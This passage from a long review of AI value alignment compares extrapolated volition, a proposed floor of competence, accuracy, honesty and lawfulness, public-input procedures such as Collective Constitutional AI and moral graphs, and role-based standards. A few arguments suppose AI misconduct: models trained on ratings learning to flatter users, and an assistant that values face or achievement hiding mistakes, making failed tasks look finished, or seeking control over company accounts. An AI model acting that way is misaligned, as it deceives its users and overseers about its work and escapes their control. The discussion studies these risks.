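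It is not clear that ethicists judge better than other people. Kim and colleagues cite research in which ethicists' intuitions hardly differed from those of ordinary people, and other work in which irrelevant details swayed moral intuitions. The jury theorem also shows that a large group can outperform a smaller group of more accurate experts. A majority of 11 independent experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time is right about 92 per cent of the time, while a majority of 101 independent members of the public who are each right 60 per cent of the time is right about 98 per cent of the time. The case for a small panel is strongest where members of the public do worse than chance or make the same errors, but experts who trained on the same books may also make the same errors.

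Kim and Hooker have tried to derive principles from consistency rather than from anyone's intuitions. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If those reasons justify him, they justify anyone in the same position. But if everyone acted on them, shops would lock up their watches and he could not get away with it. His plan fails the test because he cannot rationally believe that it would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it, and this result does not depend on what people think of stealing. The test is much less help with the questions in value surveys, such as how far to put tradition before independence, since a person can follow either priority consistently.

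Another way to improve on present opinion is to ask what people would want if they were better informed. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which concerns a future AI far more capable than any human. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A follows his request but does not really help him. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act on the wishes humanity would have if people knew more, thought faster, had a longer shared history and were closer to the people they would like to be, to the extent that those wishes agree.

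Agreement here depends partly on how strong and clear preferences are, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. If humanity's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

Asking what an improved version of a person would want works well for values that rest on factual mistakes. A father who hits his son because he thinks it will make the boy more responsible would presumably change his mind if he learned that it did the opposite. But another father may value obedience for its own sake, and evidence about outcomes might not change his mind. Someone would have to decide which of his wishes count in order to say what he would want as the person he wished he were. The is-ought gap also remains, because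 what an improved person would want is a fact about that person, and we need a reason to think that the improvements lead towards what is right.

Yudkowsky also sees a danger of abuse. He thinks that among humans, Fred's considered disagreement settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI. But today's chatbots get their values from companies, and a company that announced what its users would want if they were wiser would be making much the same claim as the politician.

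### A floor that preferences cannot override

Kazeev and Phan's June 2026 paper proposes a standard that developers could try to apply now. It starts from a conflict within people's preferences. Users say they want AI to be accurate and honest, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and models trained on those ratings learn to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would train models towards what people aspire to in an AI, and they set four minimum goals that no population's preferences may override.

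| Part of the floor | What it asks of a model | What it is answerable to |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | To solve the user's actual problem | Results, such as whether a patient recovers, on a measure chosen beforehand |
| Factual accuracy | To be right about the world | Reality, through forecasting scores and tests of whether the model's confidence is justified |
| Honesty | To avoid output that its own probabilities mark as false or misleading | Consistency between those probabilities and what it states |
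| Lawfulness | To refuse help with bribery, fabricated evidence or evading legitimate courts | Whether rules apply predictably and impersonally |

Competence is the objective, and the other three are constraints on how a model may pursue it. A model may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Nor may it exaggerate a treatment's benefits, even to get a patient to take it. If no useful answer meets all the constraints, it should refuse. The hardest cases arise when the law conflicts with honesty. Kazeev and Phan accept legal duties to omit information, such as the European "right to be forgotten", provided that developers disclose as much as the law allows. If a government requires a model to assert falsehoods, they see no way to comply and still meet the minimum standard, so the developer must obey or leave the market.

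They allow for pluralism in three tiers. The first covers surface matters, where a model should adapt its language, formality, date formats and assumptions about, for example, which country's contract law a user has in mind. The second covers a wide range of legitimate trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism or growth against conservation. Here a model should present the range of reasonable views and fit its advice to the user, since career advice that wrongly assumes an individualist outlook is incompetent. The third covers values that violate the floor, and a model should not adapt to these at all. It should not treat "bribery is fine here" as a legitimate position, or reproduce misogyny in proportion to how common it is in a population.

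### What the surveys measured

The paper's argument relies heavily on figures that seem to show how common such values are. The original surveys confirm several of these figures, but many of the figures measure what people do, or what they think happens around them, rather than what they approve of.

Kazeev and Phan write that roughly 80 per cent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month. In UNICEF's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2014), that figure is an average across 62 countries or areas, mostly low- and middle-income ones, and it includes psychological aggression such as threats and ridicule. About six in ten children experienced physical punishment, and about 17 per cent experienced its most severe forms. According to UNICEF's *Data on the situation of children in the Middle East and North Africa*, only three in ten adults worldwide think physical punishment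 is necessary, though the share is 82 per cent in Swaziland (now Eswatini). Kazeev and Phan also report the global 30 per cent, but it weakens their example, because a model that followed the majority of the world's adults would not call hitting children necessary. A model that copied what parents do might still recommend it, and so might one matched to opinion in Swaziland.

The figures on personal connections have the same problem. *Wasta* is the Arabic term for using family or social contacts to get ahead. Kazeev and Phan report that 54 per cent of people in Lebanon, 39 per cent in Palestine and 25 per cent in Jordan had used it to obtain public services, and Transparency International's *Wasta* (2019) gives the same numbers. But most of those who used it said they would not have got the service otherwise, and many people in the region regard it as a form of corruption. The survey covered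 more than 6,600 people in six countries. Transparency International's *What people think* (2019) reports that 22 per cent of those who used public services had paid a bribe in the previous year, yet 66 per cent of all respondents thought their governments were doing too little about corruption. Kazeev and Phan themselves call such behaviour a rational adaptation to bad institutions. That seems right, but it makes *wasta* a poor example of a value the majority holds.

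They also cite a European Union survey in which 68 per cent agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe that and still hate it. Their most direct evidence of approval is from the World Values Survey, in which they report that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon called accepting a bribe "never justifiable". That survey uses a ten-point scale, however, so someone who answers 2 has not said "never" but is hardly in favour. The surveys they cite on homosexuality support the point more convincingly, because they measure acceptance itself and show majorities against it across much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

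Most of these figures are good reasons not to train an AI on what people do, but weaker reasons not to train it on the values people profess, which Schwartz's questionnaires record.

### Does the floor stand up?

Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that democratically negotiated norms have a legitimacy that a list of principles lacks. They reply that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, and that present methods are hardly democratic because they follow whichever raters a company happened to pay. They would also publish the floor with its reasons and let affected communities challenge it. This is a good reply to anyone who defends ordinary preference training as democratic, but it does not establish who is entitled to set the floor. If the legitimacy of a process is separate from the quality of its results, then producing a good floor does not give anyone authority over everyone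 else. Communities that may challenge the floor but not change it also have little control over it.

Another objection is that the floor is a set of Western Enlightenment values that only looks neutral. Kazeev and Phan concede that they argue from within a tradition, but they say the floor differs in structure from the values it excludes. On their account, accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, whereas views about gender roles can't be checked against anything outside what people think. They are right that whether a vaccine works does not depend on anyone's culture. But whether an AI should put the truth before a dying patient's comfort is a value judgement that no test of accuracy can settle, so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" applies to the floor too. Kazeev and Phan bridge it partly by saying that AI developers already accept these goals, which is an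 appeal to what a rather small group of people hold. They do better when they argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any aim.

That argument gives the floor reasonable support, but the floor rules out less than the paper's examples suggest. An accurate and honest model would have to report that physical punishment harms children, but the four goals do not determine how to weigh that harm against obedience. Physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions by Kazeev and Phan's count, and same-sex relations are a crime in 67 countries. Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness as predictable and impersonal rules, not as obedience to every statute, so the floor does not require a model to support such laws or to condemn them.

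Their own criterion makes this worse. Under it, a value is a legitimate trade-off if no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and both sides respect the floor. They say that views on gender roles have no such benchmark, so a model that applied the criterion strictly would often adapt to local opinion about what women may do, which they plainly do not want. To prevent that, they need a further principle about equality or rights. That principle would be an anchor of the kind Kim and colleagues recommend, and no forecasting score or measured outcome could show that it was the right one.

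## The case for settling the standard by a fair procedure

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI rather than true ones. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth. Even someone who had found the truth could not expect to persuade everybody because, as the political philosopher John Rawls stressed, reasonable people differ deeply about what matters. People who reject a principle about equality or rights have no reason to accept an AI built on it just because someone else finds it convincing. Building one person's theory into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone else.

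On this view, a standard gets its authority from how people choose it. A fair choice can give it legitimacy, meaning that those subject to it have good reason to accept it even if they disagree with the result. Voters who lose an election usually accept the winner because their votes counted as much as anyone else's and they can try again.

Gabriel considers several ways to choose an AI's principles fairly. People could look for principles they already share, perhaps for different reasons. Human rights are his best candidate, since some people support them because they hold life sacred and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, mostly rule things out and give an AI little guidance on what to aim for. Alternatively, we could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they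 do not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. They would probably want AI to be safe and, less certainly, to leave room for human control. Or people could debate and vote on an AI's highest rules. Gabriel distinguishes this from adding up everyone's preferences, which runs into the paradoxes of voting theory.

His later work with Geoff Keeling describes alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, quote the pair's warning that aligning AI with a given moral scheme "may lead to unjust value imposition or even domination".

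### Why a survey average has no authority of its own

If legitimacy comes from the way people choose a standard, a survey of values does not provide it. In Schwartz's questionnaire, a respondent rates how much a woman who wants "to have a good time" is like her. Her answer describes her own values, but not how much weight a chatbot should give to pleasure when it advises a stranger. A devout respondent may still want a chatbot to treat an atheist's questions even-handedly.

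The people in the largest data set also did not discuss their answers with one another first, and they have no way to object if a developer trains a model on the average. The developer could not claim that they had chosen the model's values, just as a school could not claim that parents had chosen its menu if it asked what they eat at home and served the average.

One advantage of surveys is that a good sample includes people who never vote or go to public meetings. A developer could keep this advantage by asking a representative sample how an AI should behave. That would be the right question, but the respondents would still not have heard each other's reasons, and they would have no way to challenge what the developer did with their answers.

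How a developer should use information about people's disagreements also depends on what they disagree about. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, begins with easy cases. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, an AI that cannot check should treat their beliefs as evidence. If Carla wants to go skiing on holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, so the AI should look for a compromise. But suppose Emma thinks that she and Fred are morally obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they are not. It is not obvious how an AI should handle this disagreement, and Robinson identifies three kinds of solution that researchers have proposed.

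| Solution | How it treats the disagreement | What a survey of values could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what | Little, except to help find principles that everyone shares |
| Compromise | Uses people's views to find a fair or acceptable outcome | The views that the compromise has to accommodate |
| Epistemic | Treats people's views as evidence of the moral truth | Evidence, if people judge such questions better than chance |

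Robinson counts both human rights and the veil of ignorance as moral solutions, because an AI may follow the resulting principles without taking into account what the people it affects actually think. People can also disagree about whether those behind the veil would choose self-driving cars that give no special protection to their own passengers, and about how much that choice matters if most real people want the opposite. Robinson treats the search for agreement as a first step, followed by another method for resolving any remaining disagreement. She argues that designers should choose between methods by considering moral risk.

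### What a dissenter has reason to accept

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine whether current training methods give people who disagree with an AI's output any reason to accept it. They discuss training on human feedback; crowdsourcing, in which a model learns from many individual moral judgements; and constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge and revise answers by principles its developers wrote. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary by their research group, they conclude that when reasonable people disagree about an output, none of these methods provides enough evidence that it is correct or gives it enough political legitimacy.

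Suppose a woman believes that assisted dying is always wrong, and a chatbot tells her dying father that it is a reasonable choice. The company explains that its paid raters preferred answers like this one. Their preference is weak evidence that the answer is right, since the company did not pick them for their moral judgement. She also has no reason to defer to them, since she had no say in who they were or what instructions they got. A written constitution would be an improvement, because she could read the principle behind the answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the public can debate a clear list of principles much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. But being able to read the principle would not in itself give her a say in it.

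Steingrüber and Baum reply that Schuster and Kilov are criticising these methods for failing at something they were never meant to do. Alignment involves a normative problem, deciding what constraints an AI should follow, and a technical problem, getting it to follow them. Crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI are all techniques for the second. None of them is democratic or undemocratic in itself, because either a few philosophers or a vote of everyone affected can determine what a constitution says or which judgements a company trains on.

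This seems right, but the woman in the example still has no reason to accept the answer unless somebody settled the normative problem fairly. Matching a model to survey answers is also a technique, and it leaves open who decided that these answers should be the standard. A developer might train on the data from Schwartz's questionnaire because they were convenient, or a citizens' assembly might choose the same data after comparing several standards and hearing objections. The two models could be identical, but people who dislike the result could have a political reason to accept it only if the assembly made the choice.

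Steingrüber and Baum think the main reason to involve the public, rather than let experts decide, is uncertainty. If we knew which constraints were correct, we could justify them to anybody by showing that they were. But reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, and even about whether such questions have right answers. Supporters of democratic methods therefore want to justify the constraints politically, on the grounds that everyone affected had a say.

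The argument can take two forms. One is that public involvement leads to better results, perhaps because people know their own interests best or because large groups judge well. The jury theorem supports the point about large groups, but it assumes that there is a right answer, and doubt about that was part of the reason for consulting the public. The other form is that imposing values on people is wrong even if the results are good. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion, but it has to show that an AI's values can coerce its users, that this coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic decision would make it legitimate, and that a decision by experts could not.

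The claim of coercion is doubtful for an ordinary chatbot, because users who dislike its values can switch to another. It is more plausible if an employer or a benefits office chooses the system, or if every available model has much the same values. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input and adding safeguards against monopoly. The safeguards make sense on this argument, because the claim of coercion is weaker when users can easily leave.

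### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to write a constitution with the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe theirs was the first language model trained on principles the public had supplied in this way. They used Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements.

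1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. They told participants that the process would produce rules for an AI chatbot, and supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution.
3. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements, and had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
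4. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant, which left 275.
5. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers ranked each statement by its support in both groups.
6. They kept the top-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, and merged similar ones.
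7. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's.

The ranking in step 5 uses a measure called group-aware consensus. For a statement $s$ and a set of opinion groups $G$, it is

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

that is, the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees, multiplied by the same chance for the other group. The cut-off turned out to be about 0.72. Suppose 70 per cent of participants are in the first group and 30 per cent in the second. If 95 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second agree with a statement, it has the support of more than three quarters of all participants. But it scores only 0.38, so it stays out. A statement with 86 per cent support in each group scores 0.74 and gets in.

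The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions tested, and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. These results show that public input need not make a model worse. They give little evidence of how far the public got what it asked for, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

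This is clearly a better procedure than borrowing a survey, because participants knew what they were deciding and could propose rules of their own. The measure of consensus also protects minorities from being outvoted, at least if they are large enough to form an opinion group. But it does so by leaving out whatever divides the groups. Those are the questions on which a dissenter most needs a reason to accept the model's behaviour, and the constitution may not cover them. The model still has to answer them, and its earlier training will influence its answers.

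### The moral graph

Another criticism of the Polis exercise is that people agreed on statements too vague to guide a model. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) cite "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" as examples in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They propose six criteria for an alignment target, which they define as something developers can turn into a training objective.

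| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people a model affects recognise and endorse the values in it |
| Robust | Outsiders with plenty of resources cannot easily influence the target |
| Fine-grained | The values give real guidance about how the model should behave |
| Generalisable | The values carry over to situations nobody has considered |
| Auditable | People can explore and understand the target |
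| Scalable | More participants produce wiser values |

By these criteria, an average profile on Schwartz's questionnaire would be easy to audit but far from fine-grained. For example, a high score for tradition does not determine what a model should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks for advice, one of the situations Klingefjord and colleagues discuss.

Their procedure starts with a situation like this one. A chatbot interviews each participant about what a good answer should pay attention to, and turns the interview into a "values card". The researchers define a value as a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant to meet an old friend, whether it allows the intimacy you hope for is a value, but whether it is open is not. On the abortion question, one card might list whether the answer encourages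 the girl to make her own choice, and another might list whether it helps her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Each judgement becomes a link from the less wise card to the wiser one, and the links together form the moral graph. Values that participants repeatedly judge wiser rank highest.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three questions chosen to be divisive. They found that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top without anyone naming these people as experts, which is a good answer to the problem of choosing moral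 experts in advance.

The approval is impressive on such questions, and it is directly relevant to whether losers would accept a result. But it comes from people who took part. The case for the procedure also depends on acceptance by everyone else who would have to live with the model, and they didn't go through an interview.

The interviews may also make agreement easier by changing the subject. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast a rule such as "Follow the word of the religious leader" with the value of helping someone find wiser people to talk to. A person who thinks abortion is killing might well agree that this is a wise value for an adviser, yet feel that the procedure left out what matters most. The researchers could reply that a chatbot can give good advice without settling whether abortion is wrong. This reply is strong, but it relies more on an idea of how an adviser should behave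 than on agreement about the values at stake.

### Public input in 2025 and 2026

The largest developers have continued to consult the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read five to 20 conversations on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking.

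OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure for overall agreement is hard to interpret because the Spec leaves a lot open and OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec.

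Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), one change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic. OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had substantial support, one to allow more tailored political content and one to allow erotica for consenting adults. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, also reports that OpenAI turned these down because of the risks.

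The risk in the first case was that somebody could use the model to target voters individually on a large scale. That is a serious reason, but participants ranking single answers would have had little cause to think of it. In a deliberative procedure, they would have learned about the risk and then answered again. They might have changed their minds or suggested a rule that allowed some tailoring and prevented the abuse. OpenAI acknowledges that participants had no chance to weigh such trade-offs and that it did not show them the final proposals.

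A follow-up from OpenAI, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), did more to record why people disagreed. It includes the criteria that the participants wrote or rated for each conversation, about 15,000 for 986 prompts. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion asks the model to avoid moral or religious commentary and another asks for the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

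They also tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, most of whom had taken part before. People preferred the answer that met the criteria better in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons. That is well above chance, but the criteria are still far from a reliable guide to what any one person wants.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows why reasons matter even when people agree on an answer. In one example, a user writes to a chatbot in nonsense words, and a rater prefers the longer of two polite replies because the other seemed snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, we might have inferred that people want more detail. The researchers built a constitution from explanations like this and from people's written views on how AI should behave. People preferred it to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves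 and for widespread use. The method could handle input from very many people, but they don't discuss anything with each other, and some of them were only explaining why they liked an answer.

Such exercises do not seem to have shifted control to the public. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds that major developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully. It also reports that experiments funded by OpenAI ran into rapid changes in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising issues. When OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, the company said that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Anthropic's staff also write the constitution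 for its model Claude, and one employee says in a talk at Yale Law School that he helped write it (Carlsmith, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026).

### Who authorises the procedure?

A company can consult people without giving them any power. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes collective control of AI from alignment because control also depends on who takes part at which stage, which decisions they can influence, and how their input affects the outcome. In OpenAI's exercise, the company chose the conversations, the participants and the changes.

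Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, arguing that methods presented as pluralistic or collective can still be "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect". Her framework covers the criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy of the values that go into a model, and she wants developers to assess legitimacy across all of them. Applying it to Collective Constitutional AI would mean asking why the values came only from American adults, whether agreeing with a short statement is a good measure of a value, and why two opinion groups should each have a near-veto. Huang and colleagues were open about having made many such choices, but a fair vote on Polis doesn't fix the problem if the voters were chosen unfairly.

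In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a design that takes some of this into account. It is meant for national AI models developed by a public body, with Denmark as the example. Citizens and a deliberative body would keep revising the constitution and would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing and a record of who proposed it and why. An underdetermined provision would leave a matter open until the model is in use, for instance because countries' laws conflict.

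To mark a provision as contested, someone must show that the disagreement survives informed discussion, is about values rather than facts, and involves a section of society rather than a few individuals. The developer can then have the model present both positions, use the minority's version in suitable settings, or refer the matter to a person. Marking provisions this way would cover the divisive questions that Collective Constitutional AI leaves out. It would also let outsiders notice if the same group kept losing.

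So far the evidence for it comes from a computer simulation. The constitution remained stable when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body went to people with good intentions. The result is an encouraging sign that the procedure can resist trolls and organised campaigns, but it assumes that somebody has already found a trustworthy body.

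Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the first procedure decides who takes part and how they settle disagreements, before any procedure exists to authorise those decisions. The founders of states have the same problem, but their constitutions can earn acceptance later if people can change them. An AI constitution could too, but only if the public has more power over it than OpenAI's participants had over the Model Spec.

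Even then, the procedure would depend on some principles it did not produce. Beltoft and colleagues treat commitments grounded in human rights as settled from the start, and Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. The Pennsylvania convention that took the vote from Black men had no Black delegates, so a defender of fair procedures can condemn its decision without claiming to know the whole truth about justice. But that criticism relies on the moral claim that Black Pennsylvanians should have had seats, which the delegates would probably have rejected.

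## The case for values suited to an AI's role

Patients want a pharmacist to fill their prescriptions correctly, warn them about side effects and keep their medical history private. These expectations come with her job, and few patients care whether her priorities match those of the town. Some researchers similarly think that a chatbot does a job for people and should meet the standards of that job. On their view, developers should not look for a human value profile or value structure to give a chatbot, because it is not another member of the population.

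### Human motives in an assistant

Schwartz derives his ring of values from bodily and social needs that an assistant doesn't have, and several of those values look strange or risky as an assistant's own priorities. Hedonism is pleasure for oneself, and it is hard to say what an assistant that ranked it highly would pursue. An assistant that valued face, the protection of its public image, might be slow to admit a mistake. Achievement could encourage thorough work, but a model that prized visible success would also have a motive to make a failed task look finished. A model with an average human desire for power, meaning control over people and resources, might do no harm in a conversation about recipes, but the same model could do harm when running software with access to a company's accounts.

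An assistant has to understand all these motives in its users. It can't plan a good holiday without some grasp of pleasure, or help with a job application without some grasp of ambition. But understanding a value, or serving it for someone else, is different from holding it.

How much of this a developer would import depends on whether the developer matches the levels of human values or only their structure, meaning the correlations between them. The four chatbots that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested all gave less weight to power, achievement and face than the human midpoint, so moving them to the midpoint would have meant raising all three. Matching only the structure looks safer because correlations do not depend on how high the scores are, but they do require some variation. A model that gave power the lowest possible score in every conversation would have no correlation between power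 and anything else. To reproduce the human correlations, it would have to score power slightly higher in some conversations than in others. That is an odd thing to ask for, though the variation could be tiny, and then it would probably be harmless.

A human value structure might also have a practical drawback. Achievement lies beside power on the ring, and *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* found that steering a model towards one value also moves it towards that value's neighbours. A developer who made such a model more ambitious about its work might also make it somewhat more inclined to seek control. It would be better if an assistant could be made more ambitious without this side effect.

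### Standards for each role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for giving an AI values suited to its role. It argues against the common idea that an AI is aligned if it satisfies the preferences of its user, or of humanity as a whole. That idea is common partly because researchers seldom say what else they mean by values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review that builds on this critique, examined 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

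The formal argument for adding up everyone's preferences comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough to write as a utility function, that the AI's are too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

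$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is the value of outcome $x$ to person $i$, and $w_i$ is that person's fixed weight. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would turn out to be should treat each possibility as equally likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumptions that people's preferences are fixed and can be measured on a single scale. A woman torn between a better job and staying near ageing parents may not rank either option above the other. If the two were exactly tied, a slightly higher salary would settle the matter, but often it doesn't. No single number then captures how good each option is for her, and comparing her options with a stranger's is harder still. Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system trying to satisfy them.

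They propose instead that each AI should meet standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. For a general-purpose chatbot, they start from the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant would not infer what the woman above wanted from what she had said on other subjects. It would recognise that the choice is hard, help her understand both options and leave the decision to her. It would take her deeper values more seriously than a passing request, while leaving her free to change those values. It would also refuse to harm other people on her behalf, for example by helping her forge her brother's signature on their parents' papers.

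One advantage of the proposal is that it fits what developers already do. The people who rate answers during preference training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether it is what they would like for themselves. A rater who loves gossip can still mark down an answer for spreading it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the ratings are evidence about a standard, and that training should aim at the standard itself.

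Counting every rating equally may be a mistake. When most raters fail to notice an antisemitic trope, a model that learns from the majority will repeat it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by a kind of harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. In a related proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for "thick models of value" for both AI systems and institutions. These would separate people's lasting values from their fleeting preferences and take account of the social setting in which they choose.

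### Bad roles and vague ones

A job can be done well without being worth doing. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread, in the sense that one that doesn't is defective. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, point out that in this sense an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever it receives a properly authorised order, even if the target is an innocent civilian.

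So the role cannot be the whole standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would add that developers must be able to justify an AI's standards to everyone with a stake in them, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The civilian could reasonably reject the weapon's standards. But this requirement then settles much of what counts as an acceptable standard, and it brings back the difficulties of fair agreement.

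Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties are manageable. Where people have not agreed on norms, developers could use the ones they would probably agree on. If a system barely affects anyone but its owner, people can run separate systems with different aims. If it does affect others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties will at least negotiate minimum standards of safety. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. This is plausible for many jobs. For example, people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree that a translation program should translate both sides accurately.

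Matching an AI's values to its role is less plausible where the norms of a single role conflict. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) consider a social media moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child, who is still alive, and is an important historical record of what war does to civilians. A moderator should protect children, preserve historical material and leave posts alone unless there is a compelling reason to remove them, but these norms do not settle what to do with the photograph. Baum and Slavkovik argue that collecting people's judgements would only relocate the moral choice, because someone would still have to decide whose judgements count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

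A general-purpose chatbot has a much vaguer role than a moderator. The role argument rules out some motives for it and supports some restraint, but people who agree that it should be a good assistant can still disagree about a lot, such as how hard it should argue with a user who is about to do something foolish.

### Whether people want the same values from a machine

People may want a machine to act on different values from their own, which the philosopher Markus Kneer calls a value fork. The abstract of his talk *Value Forks* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) gives the example of wanting a person to obey a moral rule in a dilemma but wanting an AI to produce the best overall result. So even someone who thinks public opinion should decide an AI's values has a reason to look beyond surveys like Schwartz's, which ask people about their own values.

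Francis and Karhu argue that differences of this kind can be justified. In their main example, three unconscious patients with different blood types have a disease that will take one of three equally likely forms. Each form spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug would kill the patient who would have lived and save the others, but either all three patients must receive it or none. Once the form is known, a doctor who gives the drug knowingly kills one identifiable healthy person to save two, which most people would think wrong. But if someone programs a medical robot beforehand to give the drug, every patient's risk of death falls from two thirds to one third, so each of them has reason to want that instruction.

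An obvious objection is that the programmer already knows the robot will kill a healthy patient, whichever form the disease takes. If that killing would be wrong when it happens, it should be wrong to arrange it now. Francis and Karhu answer with an example about aspirin. Most people think that preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of headaches. Delivering millions of aspirins will almost certainly cause a few fatal road accidents, yet hardly anyone thinks we should stop the deliveries.

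The example is contrived, but ordinary chatbots raise a similar issue. A locksmith who knows that a shed belongs to his neighbour can explain to him how to open its jammed lock. A developer has to choose in advance how a model will respond to everyone who asks. The right policy may differ from what a decent person would do in a single case, and developers won't find it by surveying how people live their own lives.

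Evidence on whether the public sees things this way is mixed so far. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that in experiments by Kneer and Juri Viehoff on sharing out scarce resources, people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness above the greatest total benefit. This is the opposite of the example in Kneer's talk. But in some versions of the trolley problem, people are more willing to have a robot than a human sacrifice one person to save several. If the difference between what people want from AIs and from humans changes direction with the situation, a developer cannot simply take human values and apply a standard correction for machines.

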